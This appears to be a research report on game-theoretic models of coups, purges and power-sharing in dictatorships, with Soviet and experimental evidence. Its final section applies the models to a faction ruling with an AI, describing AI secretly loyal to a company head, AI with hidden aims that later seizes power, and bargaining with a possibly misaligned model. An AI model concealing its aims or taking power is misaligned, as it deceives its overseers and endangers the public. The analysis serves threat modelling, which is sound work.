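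In each period, the ruler decides whether to try to grab more power. His partners see only a sign of a grab, such as the sudden transfer of a regional commander, which is more likely after a grab but sometimes appears without one. They then decide whether to attempt a coup, which is less likely to succeed the stronger the ruler is. If he survives, he keeps any power he has grabbed.

A simple numerical example, made up for this report, shows how the threat works. It assumes what the future is worth to each side, which a full model would derive from later play. Suppose future rule is worth 10 in total, of which the ruler expects 6 and his partners 4. After an unpunished grab by the ruler, he expects 7 and they expect 3. A successful coup gives the partners all 10, and a failed one leaves them with nothing.

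If the coup's chance of success is above 40 percent, the partners do better by removing even an honest ruler. If it is below 30 percent, they do better by tolerating a grab, even one they are sure about. The ruler's conduct affects their choice only when the chance is between 30 and 40 percent.

If a coup has a 35 percent chance of success and the partners can see every grab, the ruler can expect 0.65 × 7, or 4.55, if he makes a grab and 6 if he doesn't. So he keeps to the agreement, and nobody attempts a coup.

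Suppose the alarming sign appears 60 percent of the time after a grab and 10 percent of the time without one. If the ruler never made a grab, his partners would know that every alarm was false and ignore it, so he could grab safely. If he always did, they would strike after every alarm, and he would do better to stop. In equilibrium, both sides therefore act somewhat unpredictably, with the ruler making a grab in one period out of seven on average and his partners striking after 79 percent of alarms. Half of their coups target a ruler who made no grab in that period.

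In each period, the ruler has about a 5 percent chance of losing office and a 12 percent chance of making a grab and surviving it, so he is more likely to become stronger before he loses office. If a single grab lowered a coup's chance of success to 15 percent, a coup would be worth only 1.5 to the partners. If another grab would still leave them with 2, they would tolerate further grabs, even ones they could see.

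Svolik calls a dictatorship *contested* while the ruling coalition can still credibly threaten a coup, and *established* once the ruler has gathered too much power for that threat to be credible. He uses the distinction to explain why some dictators fall within a few years and others rule for decades. On this account, a ruler may have a long and secure reign because his early power grabs didn't provoke a successful coup, even if he has no special talent for governing.

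Partners who understand this have a reason to strike early, but each would prefer that someone else take the risk. This problem gets worse as the coalition grows, because any one partner's help matters less. A model that treats the ruling coalition as a single player omits the problem.

The ruler can also purge his partners openly. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, Koga (2013) argues that purging strong rivals may provoke an immediate coup, but makes the ruler safer later by weakening those who could punish him. A ruler who weighs these effects would want to strike when his partners are temporarily weak, for example while their troops are away at the border.

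### Councils that let partners see

If partners attempt coups against innocent rulers because they lack information, both sides would gain from more openness. Boix and Svolik (2013) use this shared gain to explain parties, legislatures and advisory councils. In their model, a ruler and several allies agree to divide the proceeds of office. The ruler knows how much there is to divide, but the allies know only what he gives them. The allies then decide whether to rebel, and a rebellion can succeed only if enough of them join.

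In another example made up for this report, a regime takes in 10 in a good year and 4 in a bad one, and one year in five is bad. The ruler has promised his allies half. In a good year he could hand over 2, claim the year was bad, and keep 8 instead of 5. If the allies never rebel after a small payment, he will claim a bad year every time.

Suppose the ruler's future in office is worth 30 and a rebellion succeeds half the time. Lying gains him 3. To deter this, the allies need to rebel after at least one in five small payments, so that a liar loses 3 on average. But an honest ruler also makes small payments in bad years, so he would face a rebellion about once every 25 years through no fault of his own.

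A council that examines the ruler's accounts prevents these pointless rebellions. His allies can see when a year really was bad, so they need to rebel only if he lies. Since lying would provoke a rebellion, he has no reason to lie, and the allies never need to rebel.

But the council does not reduce the strength the allies need. Even if they are sure to rebel when the ruler steals, the threat deters him only if the rebellion has at least a 10 percent chance of success, since he stands to lose 30 and gain 3. If the chance is lower, he will keep stealing even when the council records his thefts accurately. Boix and Svolik accordingly argue that power-sharing through institutions works only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel, and that it breaks down when power shifts markedly towards the ruler.

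The allies' strength depends partly on whether they can act together. If there are ten equally strong allies and a rebellion needs six, each will join only if he expects at least five others to do so. A council also helps with this, because the allies all learn of the offence at the same time and know that the others have learned of it. But if the ruler wins over five allies, the remaining five are too few to rebel, however well informed they are.

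In *Accessing the State*, Meng questions whether institutions that provide information can constrain a ruler. She argues that institutions do so only when they give other members of the elite access to the state. A minister, for example, controls money and appointments, which he can use to build a following of his own. Over time this shifts the distribution of power and makes him a plausible challenger, so the ruler has to take the threat of rebellion seriously.

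Her argument is strongest, and Boix and Svolik's weakest, when a rebellion has almost no chance of success, because then only something that makes the allies stronger will help them. When a rebellion has a reasonable chance, the example suggests that information is valuable by itself, since it prevents rebellions against an honest ruler. Real councils often both inform the allies and strengthen them, because politburo members tend also to run ministries, so it is hard to know which effect is responsible when a regime with a politburo lasts.

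### Why a ruler might want a court that can depose him

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, gives a reason for a ruler to set up a council that can remove him, even if his partners do not force him to. Before he can rule, he has to persuade people to fight for him, and they will fight only if they believe he will reward them after he wins.

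The players are a leader and his captains, each of whom brings a unit of troops. The winner of a battle rules an island that yields a revenue R per year. Challengers then arrive at random, on average μ times a year, and the ruler has to defeat each one to stay in power. With n captains against a rival's m, he wins with probability

p = nˢ/(nˢ + mˢ),

where s determines how much an advantage in numbers matters. At s = 1.5, twice as many captains win about 74 percent of battles (this report's own calculation).

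A captain pays a cost c each time he fights and receives an income y for as long as his leader rules. He discounts future income at a rate δ per year. Just before a battle, he compares the certain cost c with the chance p of surviving to enjoy his income and fight again. He is willing to fight when

y ≥ c(δ + μ)/p.

Captains therefore ask for less when they expect to win, so a leader with few supporters has to offer each of them much more than a leader with a large force does.

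In peacetime, the ruler doesn't need the captains to collect revenue. Myerson imagines an island of peasants who meet at ripe fields. If two of them claim the same harvest, they fight and both lose, so each does best to follow whatever decision he expects the other to follow. A recognised ruler can therefore decide who gets the harvest, and charge for the decision, without an army. He can cheat the captains who put him in power and still collect revenue, at least until the next challenger appears.

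What a leader can credibly promise his captains depends on what happens after he cheats one of them. Myerson compares several arrangements. An *absolute* leader deals with each captain separately, so only the cheated captain deserts him. In a *weak court*, the captains meet, learn of the offence and all refuse to fight in the next battle. In a *strong court*, the captains' loss of confidence in the leader brings an immediate challenge that topples him.

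He works through an example with R = 90, c = 5, δ = 0.05, s = 1.5 and μ = 0.2, so a challenger comes every five years on average.

| Arrangement | If the leader cheats one captain | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute leader | That captain deserts | About 12 captains |
| Weak court | Nobody fights for him in the next battle | About 16 captains |
| Strong court | He loses power at once | About 38 captains |

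If every leader can commit to the force he prefers just before a battle, each has 30 captains. Against an equal rival, each captain needs an income of 2.5, so the leader pays out 75 of his yearly revenue of 90. The remaining 15 a year, together with his prospects in later battles, makes ruling worth 100 to him. If he stopped paying and kept the whole revenue until the next challenger defeated him, he would get 360. Under a weak court he would do that, and the captains can foresee it, so none fights for him. Under a strong court he would get nothing by cheating, so he pays. A leader who wants power therefore does better if his supporters can depose him.

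A weak court becomes less useful as challengers become rarer. Myerson proves that a leader with such a court will pay his supporters less than pμ/(δ + μ) of the revenue. For evenly matched rivals (p = 1/2) and a discount rate δ of 5 percent, this limit is 40 percent if a challenger comes every five years (μ = 0.2) and about 8 percent if one comes every hundred years (μ = 0.01), by this report's own calculation. If a ruler has no outside enemies, the only threat to him can come from people able to start a challenge themselves.

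The captains also have to watch whom the leader recruits, because if he could replace them freely, he would have no reason to pay them for past service. In Myerson's model, the court therefore accepts each new supporter, so that the newcomer knows the others will treat an offence against him as an offence against them.

A captain would lose by making a false complaint, because his place has value only while the others trust the leader. He therefore complains only if he has already lost that value himself.

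The same fact creates a problem for the punishment. In the example, each captain's place is worth 10 in peacetime (this report's calculation from Myerson's formula). When the leader cheats one man, the other 29 are supposed to give up 10 each. No single captain wants to fight for a leader whom everyone else has deserted, so desertion is an equilibrium. But the 29 would all be better off if they met without the victim and agreed to keep supporting the leader. Bernheim and colleagues' coalition-proof test checks for joint changes of plan like this one. Myerson's punishment depends on a shared belief that a leader who cheats one supporter will cheat the rest.

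Captains who share everything equally form a smaller group than captains who obey one leader, because every newcomer takes a full share, whereas a leader can hire him for the lowest income he will accept. With the same numbers, such oligarchies settle at 18 members. By this report's own calculation, an oligarchy of 18 would beat a leader with 30 captains only about 32 percent of the time, so outside competition favours a single leader with a strong court.

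Myerson regards tyrants who terrorised their own courtiers, like Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, as exceptions. They could sow enough suspicion to stop anyone from coordinating against them. But he argues that supporters would not have helped such a man to power if they had expected this, so his early supporters must have misjudged him. He may well be right, but his argument offers only limited assurance to people who have already helped a leader to power.

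### When a ruler needs no council

Gehlbach and colleagues simplify Myerson's model to a leader and two notables, who can help him in each of two periods. The leader survives a period for certain if both help, with probability q if only one does, and not at all if neither does. He can pay them between the periods. Each notable sees only his own payment unless there is a council, which lets him also see whether the leader has paid the other notable.

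Suppose there are two notables, and helping the leader costs each of them 3 per period. If the leader survives to the end, each notable gets 4 and the leader gets 5. The general conditions come from Gehlbach and colleagues, and the numbers are this report's own. A notable who helps twice spends 6 and gets 4, so the leader has to pay him 2. After paying both notables, the leader keeps 1.

Without a council, he could pay only one notable. He would save 2 but survive the second period only with probability q, so his expected payoff would be 5q − 2. This is more than the 1 he gets from paying both when q is above 0.6. At q = 0.7, both notables know that he would be tempted to cheat one of them, so they don't help him at the start. With a council, he would lose the support of both if he cheated either one, so he pays both.

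When q is below 0.6, the leader needs both notables badly enough to pay them even without a council. When q is above 0.75, 4q exceeds the cost of 3, so one notable's help is effective enough that each would rather help in the second period whatever the leader has done. Their threat to abandon him is therefore not credible, even if they can see each other's payments.

The council therefore solves the problem only for leaders of intermediate power. Weak leaders can already make believable promises, and a very strong leader's supporters cannot credibly threaten to desert him. The existence of a council is also poor evidence that it restrains anyone, because a ruler may have set it up when he needed it and since become too powerful for it to restrain him.

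### Why weak rulers choose mediocre deputies

Partners in the models so far benefit from better information, but a ruler may prefer a deputy who is less well informed. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Egorov and Sonin study a ruler who appoints a vizier, or chief minister, knowing that an enemy may try to win him over. The ruler cannot tell a strong plot from a weak one. The vizier gets some indication of the enemy's strength, which he judges more accurately the more competent he is, and then decides whether to stay loyal or join the plot. Gehlbach credits Egorov and Sonin with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

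To see where the trade-off comes from, suppose that 30 percent of plots are strong enough to succeed if the vizier joins, and that every plot fails without him. Loyalty is worth 4 to him, joining a successful plot is worth 8, and joining a failed one costs him everything. (The example is this report's own simplification.)

A vizier who can't tell which plots are strong would expect to get 0.3 × 8, or 2.4, by joining, so he stays loyal. One with perfect judgment would join every strong plot and refuse every weak one. A vizier with imperfect judgment joins a plot that looks strong only if it is more likely than not to succeed, which requires his judgment to be right more than 70 percent of the time.

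In this example, both the mediocre vizier and the able one would betray their master if it benefited them, but the mediocre one doesn't trust his own judgment of when it would.

A weaker ruler can tolerate less competence in his vizier. If 40 percent of plots are strong, the vizier stays loyal only when his judgment is right at most 60 percent of the time. If only 10 percent are strong, the ruler can safely employ a vizier who is right 90 percent of the time.

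The ruler may still accept some risk for the sake of good government. Suppose that 30 percent of plots are strong, and that his rule is worth 10 with a vizier who is right 70 percent of the time and 12 with one who is right 90 percent of the time. The abler vizier will successfully join 27 percent of all plots. The ruler prefers him as long as a plot occurs in fewer than about 62 percent of periods. A ruler who expects plots more often than that chooses the less able vizier, so his government gets worse when it is already in danger.

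The ruler could also try to buy loyalty. If staying loyal were worth 6 to the vizier instead of 4, the ruler could trust a vizier whose judgment was correct as much as 87.5 percent of the time. But this works only if the vizier believes the payments will continue, and he may doubt that, just as Myerson's captains may doubt the promises made to them.

The argument depends on people who are good at governing also being good at judging plots. That is probably true of a spy chief, whose job is to know who is strong. But a gifted finance minister may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a colonel's plot will succeed, in which case a ruler could safely employ him. In an article for a general audience, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin calls the model a "toy model", useful for illustration but often impractical for precise forecasts.

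Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, offers another explanation. In his model, a subordinate does a job and also chooses how loyal to be, and his loyalty determines the ruler's chance of survival. That loyalty depends on his options elsewhere. If the next ruler would employ an able minister but dismiss a mediocre one, the mediocre one has more reason to protect the present ruler. This would apply to the finance minister too, since it does not require him to know anything about plots.

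In Egorov and Sonin's model, the vizier can betray the ruler to an enemy. In *A Relational Theory of Autocracy*, a paper in progress by Luo, Pantoja and Gehlbach, the subordinate can try to take the ruler's place himself. A competent subordinate is therefore dangerous even without an outside enemy, and the danger would presumably be greatest with one as capable as an advanced AI system might be.

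### What stops the stronger side from purging the weaker?

The elimination game and these four models give different answers, and they depend to different degrees on who can see what.

| Model | What restrains the stronger side | When this fails | If everyone could see everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination game | Plotters fear that they will be next | A subgroup is strong enough to win and safe from itself | No change, since everyone already can |
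| Svolik | The partners might win a coup | The ruler is too strong for a coup to be worth trying | No grabs and no coups in the example, while the threat remains credible |
| Boix and Svolik | The allies might rebel together | Too few can or will rebel | The allies would not need a council to check the accounts |
| Myerson | The leader needs his captains against challengers, or they can depose him | Challengers are rare and the court is weak | An absolute leader would be in the position of one with a weak court |
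| Egorov and Sonin's vizier | The ruler needs his deputy's work | The deputy becomes too good at judging plots | The deputy would join every plot that could win |

In their survey, Egorov and Sonin distinguish models driven by information from models of commitment and coalition formation, many of which would work the same way if everyone were perfectly informed. The elimination game belongs to the second group. The vizier model depends most on hidden information, because the deputy's ignorance keeps him loyal. The other three models combine both kinds of mechanism, and some of their examples let us measure how much each contributes.

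In Myerson's numerical example, which is the clearest, the captains' ability to remove the leader strengthens his recruiting much more than their ability to see what he has done. Moving from an absolute leader to a weak court changes only what the captains know about each other, and the size of the rival force against which the leader can recruit rises from about 12 captains to about 16. Moving from a weak court to a strong one gives the captains no new information, but the leader now loses his position at once if they distrust him, and the figure rises from 16 to 38.

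In the other examples, better information reduces mistaken coups and makes a threat easier to carry out, but it cannot create a threat where the partners have no means of hurting the ruler. In the version of Svolik's model above, a partner with perfect information still does nothing once a coup is too unlikely to succeed. The same is true of allies who see every entry in the accounts, and of two notables whose leader can rule with the support of either one alone.

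The elimination game shows a gap in the models with a coup. Svolik's partners can threaten the ruler only if they would want to carry out the coup, which depends on what they expect from each other afterwards. If the ruler is the strongest man in {3, 4, 5}, he has nothing to fear, because his two partners would not be safe with each other. If he is the strongest in {3, 4, 5, 10}, the threat is real. Partners restrain a ruler only if they could last without him (this report's inference from combining the models). A ruler might therefore choose partners who distrust each other or are too unequal to share power without him.

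Partners who would rather serve a new ruler than take power themselves have a similar problem. In selectorate theory (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2003), a ruler needs the support of W people out of a larger group of S who are eligible. In the one-period version that Gehlbach and colleagues present, a challenger with a budget R can promise R/W to each of the people he needs. But once in power he may replace them with others he likes better, and a defector has only a W/S chance of being among those he keeps. The promise is therefore worth R/S, and the present ruler can keep his supporters by paying each of them that much. If W is 10 and S is 100, he spends a tenth of the budget and keeps the rest (this report's own calculation). Myerson's leader, with 30 captains, had to give up five-sixths. The difference is largely because Myerson's captains bear the cost of fighting and can all desert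 at once, while a defector here bears no such cost but risks losing his place.

Much of this machinery has no effect when the ruler has only one partner. The partner already knows whether the ruler has cheated him, and a court has no other captains to inform, so an absolute leader and a leader with a weak court are in the same position. There is also no one else to desert with him. The ruler may still keep the partner if he needs him against outside challengers, if the partner has a fair chance of winning a coup by himself, or if the partner is worth more to him than he takes. A council can help the partner check the accounts, which matters when the ruler might misreport them. But if the ruler can safely remove the partner and do as well without him, complete openness between them only lets the partner foresee his removal.

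## What history and experiments show

Testing the elimination game against history requires knowing how strong each member of a ruling group was before a purge, which regimes don't publish. Most of the historical evidence consists of records of who held office, who lost it and who died, which are easier to find. In a laboratory, experimenters can assign the powers themselves, so the test is more direct, but the players risk only a few dollars.

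### Stalin's Politburo

The paper that presents the elimination game illustrates it with the Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Soviet Communist Party. Of the 40 members appointed between 1919 and 1952, only 12 survived through 1952. The Politburo itself decided to execute 17 of the 28 who died, and two others killed themselves.

Acemoglu and colleagues simplify the committee to five men with powers 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 under majority rule. In Egorov and Sonin's account, Stalin has 20 and Lavrentiy Beria, the former head of the secret police, has 10. The three weakest are Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin.

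The five men's combined power is 42, so a purge needs more than 21. Stalin has 20 and cannot rule alone. He could dominate any smaller group that included him, because leaving out even the weakest man reduces the others' combined power from 22 to 19. The only winning group without him is the other four together, and it would not last, because the three weakest would then purge Beria. No smaller group can both win and last, so all five stay.

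| Who dies | The strongest survivor against the rest | Who rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The man with 3 | Stalin's 20 against 19 | Stalin alone |
| The man with 4 | Stalin's 20 against 18 | Stalin alone |
| The man with 5 | Stalin's 20 against 17 | Stalin alone |
| Beria | Stalin's 20 against 12 | Stalin alone |
| Stalin | Beria's 10 against 12 | {3, 4, 5} |

(Acemoglu and colleagues give the outcomes; the comparisons in the middle column are this report's own working.)

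The last row matches what happened in 1953. Stalin died in March, and Beria took charge of the police and state security. His colleagues had him arrested in June and executed in December. In the model, he falls because he is too strong to be a safe partner for any of the others.

But Acemoglu and colleagues chose these powers to fit events whose outcome they already knew. With powers of 22 for Stalin and 2, 4, 7 and 10 for the others, all five would again stay while Stalin lived, and he would again rule alone if any of the others died. After Stalin's death, however, the man with 2 would lose his place and the man with 10 would keep his (this report's own calculation). The model could therefore have fit Beria's survival just as easily.

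Predicting Beria's fall in advance would not have required exact numbers for each leader's power. With four men left, the strongest is purged if he is weaker than the other three combined and none of those three could overpower the other two (this report's own derivation). Someone who believed in March 1953 that both conditions held among the Soviet leaders could have predicted the purge. Historians would have to judge whether the evidence available then supported those beliefs. The committee also had ten full members at the time, which complicates applying a result for four.

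The model also implies that the three remaining men should have been safe from each other. But Malenkov lost the premiership in February 1955 and his seat on the committee in 1957. Bulganin, who replaced him as premier, lost that post to Khrushchev in 1958. Khrushchev had become head of the party in September 1953 and could promote his own supporters, so a shift in power may explain why the trio broke up. The elimination game doesn't include such shifts, however, and gives no reason to expect the man with the least power to prevail.

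Acemoglu and colleagues also apply the example to the 1930s. They compare the suicides of two members, Mikhail Tomsky and Sergo Ordzhonikidze, to the death of the man with power 5, which makes the coalition unstable. Executions of many current and former members followed. The example would predict that Stalin ended up ruling alone, but he still had colleagues.

They note that some of the victims had earlier voted to execute Nikolai Bukharin and Alexei Rykov, and regard this as consistent with the model because allies in one purge became victims of the next. This does show that allies could not rely on each other's promises. But in the model's equilibrium, nobody votes for a purge if he expects it to lead to his own. These men either failed to foresee their own fate or thought that voting no would be just as dangerous. The second explanation seems quite plausible under Stalin, but the model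 leaves it out because players face no penalty for voting no.

Another purge followed the death of Andrei Zhdanov in 1948, after nine years in which no Politburo member had been executed. Beria and Malenkov were then able to have Zhdanov's associates killed. This fits the fragility result, since the loss of one member makes a self-enforcing group unstable. Acemoglu and colleagues concede, however, that the purge might instead reflect competition between two groups within the Politburo. The choice of victims favours that reading, because if every member had been acting for himself, there would have been no particular reason to target Zhdanov's associates.

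Historical work gives some support to the assumption that Stalin had less than half of the power. Egorov and Sonin cite a study of his last decade by Gorlizki and Khlevniuk, who conclude that even he could not act without first building a temporary coalition. This roughly fits the assumption that he held 20 of 42 units of power. The assumption is harder to believe for the late 1930s, when most of the executions took place.

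Rulers may also purge for reasons that the elimination game doesn't include. The same survey describes work by Montagnes and Wolton and by Rozenas, who use purges under Stalin and Mao to study how violence affects the performance and selection of subordinates. A ruler might kill to frighten the survivors into working harder, even if he doesn't want a larger share of the pie. The Politburo's death toll is consistent with either motive, so we can't use it to determine which model is right.

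### Who gets into the cabinet?

The Politburo is an extreme case. Gehlbach and colleagues cite Svolik's finding that about one-third of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 involved overt violence. Baturo and Olar argue that elite politics in such regimes is often "quite mundane and non-violent". They also warn that researchers may confuse purges with ordinary reshuffles, or notice dramatic dismissals and overlook quiet ones. Researchers who count purges therefore have to decide, for example, whether to include a minister who is made an ambassador.

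Another approach is to look at who is in government. In *How Is Power Shared in Africa?*, Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2015) used the ethnicity of cabinet ministers since independence to examine whether a narrow ethnic group usually monopolises power until a coup transfers it to another. The sample covers 15 countries from 1960 to 2004, according to Quartz's *African governments are surprisingly ethnically inclusive but that's never stopped coups*.

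Francois and colleagues found that ruling coalitions were surprisingly large, and that ethnic groups held posts, including the most powerful ministries, in proportion to their share of the population. But the ruler's own group got more than its share. In an earlier version of the paper, they describe this advantage as substantial but no different from the usual bonus for the party that forms a government in a parliamentary democracy.

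Egorov and Sonin say the elimination game "squares well" with this evidence, and it does in two respects. The coalitions were larger than Riker's principle would suggest, and the proportional sharing of posts resembles the model's standard rule for dividing the pie. Earlier support for that rule came from parliamentary governments, so the evidence from African cabinets is a useful addition.

Agreement on these points does not test the elimination logic. Suppose each ethnic group is a player whose power is its share of the population, and the shares are 31, 24, 20, 14 and 11 percent. Under majority rule, the ruling coalition would be {24, 20, 11}, which excludes the largest group and, in total, 45 percent of the population (this report's own calculation). Proportional representation of all five groups would contradict the model on this reading. Measuring power differently or adding a penalty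 for purges could reconcile the model with that outcome, but then the cabinet data would no longer be evidence for the original version.

Francois and colleagues also explain the pattern differently, arguing that leaders share posts because outsiders might start a revolution and insiders might stage a coup. The elimination game includes no threat of revolution, because people who have been excluded can do nothing. The threat of a coup is closer to the one in Svolik's model of a ruler and his partners.

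Francois and colleagues show theoretically that resources may be badly distributed among ordinary people even when every group's elite gets its proportional share. A minister from a small group may keep most of what he receives, so a balanced cabinet is better evidence of bargains among leaders than of benefits to their followers.

Newson and Trebbi (2018) studied authoritarian elites in Sub-Saharan Africa and China and concluded, in a passage quoted by Egorov and Sonin, that "the prevailing view of winner-take-all contests can be clearly rejected." This counts against Tullock's expectation that one man usually ends up with everything. But a list of office-holders would look the same if no faction could defeat the others or if some members were holding back from a purge they could win. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need evidence that somebody could have won a purge and that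 the people he needed refused because they feared being next.

### Two-man and three-man rule

Acemoglu and colleagues predict that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. This prediction looks much easier to check, since it requires only counting members, but it is unclear whether anyone has compared it with a list of actual juntas.

Such a count would need careful interpretation. Many military juntas have had one member each from the army, navy and air force, as Argentina's did in 1976, so juntas of three could be common simply because many countries have three armed services. The official membership may also differ from the number of people who hold power. One man may make every decision in a junta of three, and a president who officially rules alone may have an equally powerful army chief.

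Studying ruling groups of three that lose a member would be more informative. If the model is right, the remaining pair should break up sooner than an intact trio, regardless of why the group had three members. Deaths from illness or accident would be the best cases, because the other members did not cause them.

This report's own comparison of the model with two cases from Rome suggests that the results may be mixed. Caesar, Pompey and Crassus dominated Roman politics together until Crassus died in battle in 53 BC, and Caesar and Pompey were at war by 49 BC, as the model would predict. A generation later, Octavian forced Lepidus, the weakest member, out of another group of three, and Octavian and Antony later went to war. In the model, the weaker of the two should have tried to keep Lepidus in.

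Sparta, however, had two kings at a time for several centuries. The model requires a pair that nobody else can restrain, but Sparta's elected officials and council of elders could act against a king. A test of the model would have to separate restrained pairs from unrestrained ones.

### Do players foresee the next purge?

At the University of Hawaii, 132 undergraduates played a version of the elimination game. In each game, three players with powers 20, 35 and 45 competed for a pot of $5. Under majority rule, the model predicts that all three stay, as it does for powers 3, 4 and 5, and receive $1, $1.75 and $2.25.

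The experimenters randomly formed new groups for every game and ran up to 15 games per session, the first two for practice. In the earlier paid games, all three players stayed only about 30 percent of the time, and one player usually ended up with the whole pot. In later games, all three stayed about 40 percent of the time. The model predicted the outcomes rather poorly.

The most revealing choice is whether Player 20 accepts an offer of partnership, which he should refuse if he foresees the next purge.

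| Offer to Player 20 | Accepted in earlier games | Accepted in later games |
|---|---|---|
| From Player 35 | 47 percent | 33 percent |
| From Player 45 | 38 percent | 40 percent |

A majority of weak players refused, and with experience they became more wary of Player 35 but not of Player 45. Their own proposals improved more clearly. Player 20 proposed keeping everyone 41 percent of the time in the earlier games and 76 percent of the time in the later ones.

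Accepting an invitation was usually a mistake. When Player 20 accepted one from Player 35, Player 35 went on to take everything in 70 percent of cases. For Player 45 the figure was 75 percent. The remaining pairs survived, although the model predicts that none should. Perhaps some of the stronger players thought it unfair to betray a partner, or hoped for similar treatment when they were weak, but the experiment could not distinguish between these motives.

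Player 35 made an average of $2.84 by offering Player 20 a partnership, compared with $1.80 by proposing that everyone stay. Even a player who understood the game perfectly could therefore propose a purge, because he had a good chance of meeting a weak player who did not understand it, and he usually lost little if the offer failed. These results complicate the idea that juntas shrink because their members are short-sighted, since one trusting member can be enough to bring down a group in which everyone else foresees the outcome.

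Larger stakes may make players more careful. When the last game was for $50, all three players stayed 62 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent when it was for $5 or $20. The difference was not statistically significant in a comparison of whole sessions, though a regression using all the games did find an effect of the $50 pot. These results don't show that generals, who risk their lives, would be more careful still, because the students could learn by losing a few dollars and playing again, while a general who misjudges his partner may not get another chance.

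### A partner who is too strong

*Too Big to Prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2021) tested a closely related prediction with 240 participants at Wuhan University in China. Each group had one strong player with either 7 or 9 votes and three weak players with 4 votes each. A coalition needed a majority of all votes to win a prize, so the strong player needed one partner, while the three weak players could win together.

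In some sessions, players formed a coalition and agreed on a binding division of the prize at the same time. In others, they formed the coalition first and divided the prize afterwards, which required more than two-thirds of the coalition's votes.

At this threshold (α = 2/3), a strong player with 7 votes against 4 still needs his partner's consent. With 9 against 4, he has 69 percent of the votes and can take the whole prize. The three weak players are safe from each other because any two of them have exactly two-thirds of the trio's votes, and they would need more than that.

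The table shows how often the winning coalition consisted of the strong player and one weak player.

| How players divided the prize | Strong player has 7 votes | Strong player has 9 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement in advance | 86 percent | 95 percent |
| Division afterwards | 89 percent | 37 percent |
| Division afterwards, with messages beforehand | 91 percent | 35 percent |

Two extra votes made little difference to the strong player when agreements were binding. When agreements were not binding, the extra votes lowered his chance of being in the winning coalition from 93 to 49 percent and his average share of the prize from 47 to 32 percent. About half of the winning coalitions then consisted of the three weak players. Ke and colleagues note that this resembles the elimination game, in which a strong player may be more likely to lose his place.

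This is good evidence that people avoid a partner who could later take everything, and that enforceable agreements remove the problem. It tests only part of the elimination game, since players divided the prize once after forming a coalition and never faced a series of purges. The weak players also had equal votes, so they did not have to work out which of them might dominate the others, as Officers 2 and 4 must in {2, 4, 7, 10}.

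The strong players were also less ruthless than the theory assumes. When they had 9 votes and a single partner, they offered the partner nothing in only 43 percent of cases. Weak players in such pairs received 26 percent of the prize on average, which was less than the 33 percent they received in a coalition of three weak players but much better than being purged.

Messages did not help the strong players with 9 votes, which may be because the weak players had reason to ignore them. On average, the strong players said they would accept 49 percent of the prize and then demanded 70 percent. More than half of their messages about the division were untrustworthy by the experimenters' measure.

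Talking can help people coordinate. In a laboratory study of lasting coalitions, Baron, Bowen and Nunnari found that coalitions formed more often and lasted longer when players could communicate. Private conversations led to more majority coalitions and fewer that included everyone. A ruler might therefore worry more about what his ministers say to each other in private than about what they promise him.

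Pairs are common in experiments where the excluded player keeps a vote. In *The dynamics of coalition formation* (Tremewan and Vanberg, 2015), groups of three bargained repeatedly over payments, which they received only while a majority agreed on the division. The most common agreement was an equal split between two players. Neither partner could cut the other out without the third player's support, a protection that the pairs in Hawaii lacked. The contrast fits the theory, although the experiments differed in other ways.

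All these experiments used human players, so the results don't establish how well language models would foresee a purge. A game in which models form alliances and vote each other out could be a useful test, but only with the right rules. If eliminated players choose the winner, as in the television contest *Survivor*, a traitor has to worry about their votes. If every player has one vote, a pair is stable. A direct test would need unequal powers, permanent exclusion and no enforceable promises. It should also record whether a weak model refuses an offer from a stronger one, because a group can stay together through caution, confusion or agreeableness.

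## A faction and an AI as two players

Suppose that a few officials or executives have seized a country with the help of an AI system, and treat these people as a single player, the faction. The ruling coalition has one member if the AI is a tool that reliably obeys the faction, and two if the AI has aims of its own and would act against the faction to further them. (This doesn't require the AI to be conscious. A player in game theory only has to choose consistently, as if it ranked the possible outcomes.)

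### Tool or player?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concentrate on the first case in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a state. A leader has to earn and keep the allegiance of human soldiers and officials, but developers could make an entire AI workforce loyal to one person. That person would then need few human supporters to take power, and could afterwards replace even their closest allies with AI.

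An obedient AI can break up a stable group of humans. The AI has no vote and takes no share of the pie, but it adds to its owner's power. If Officer 5 in {3, 4, 5} acquires an AI with a power of 3, he has a total of 8 against the others' combined 7 and can remove them both (this report's own calculation).

An AI may obey only some orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority. The robots therefore carry out some of his illegal orders. A robot that refuses an order isn't necessarily seeking power, so it need not be a player. But the faction can count on the robot's power only for orders it will carry out. Suppose a faction has a power of 4 and its AI has a power of 6, and the AI will fight foreign armies but not protesters. The faction then has a power of 10 against an invasion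 but 4 against an uprising (this report's own example).

An AI may also obey someone other than the faction. Forethought describes how the head of an AI company could have his systems build the next generation to be secretly loyal to him, and how that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors until it reached the army's systems. A faction that relied on those systems would be sharing power with him, perhaps without knowing it.

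The AI might also have hidden aims of its own. Forethought says a coup using such a system might succeed for a while, until the AI seized power for itself. If the AI's aims were obviously different, people would be less likely to attempt a coup with it. A faction that ends up ruling alongside an AI player has therefore probably mistaken it for a tool. If the faction has a power of 3 and the AI has 5, the faction believes it has a power of 8 and no rival, but the AI is actually the stronger of the two.

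The faction could try to find out by bargaining. Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of the Forethought report, has discussed a different case, in which an AI company offers deals to a model that may not share its goals. He thinks much of the benefit may come from learning that the model is misaligned, since a model that everyone trusted might behave very differently when given a serious offer. He also takes seriously the warning that negotiating is riskier for the AI than for the humans, because they may learn its secrets while it forgets the conversation by default. The suggested remedy is for the company to promise compensation to a model that reveals its misalignment. A faction that has just overthrown the courts would struggle to make such a promise credible.

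### The stronger side removes the weaker

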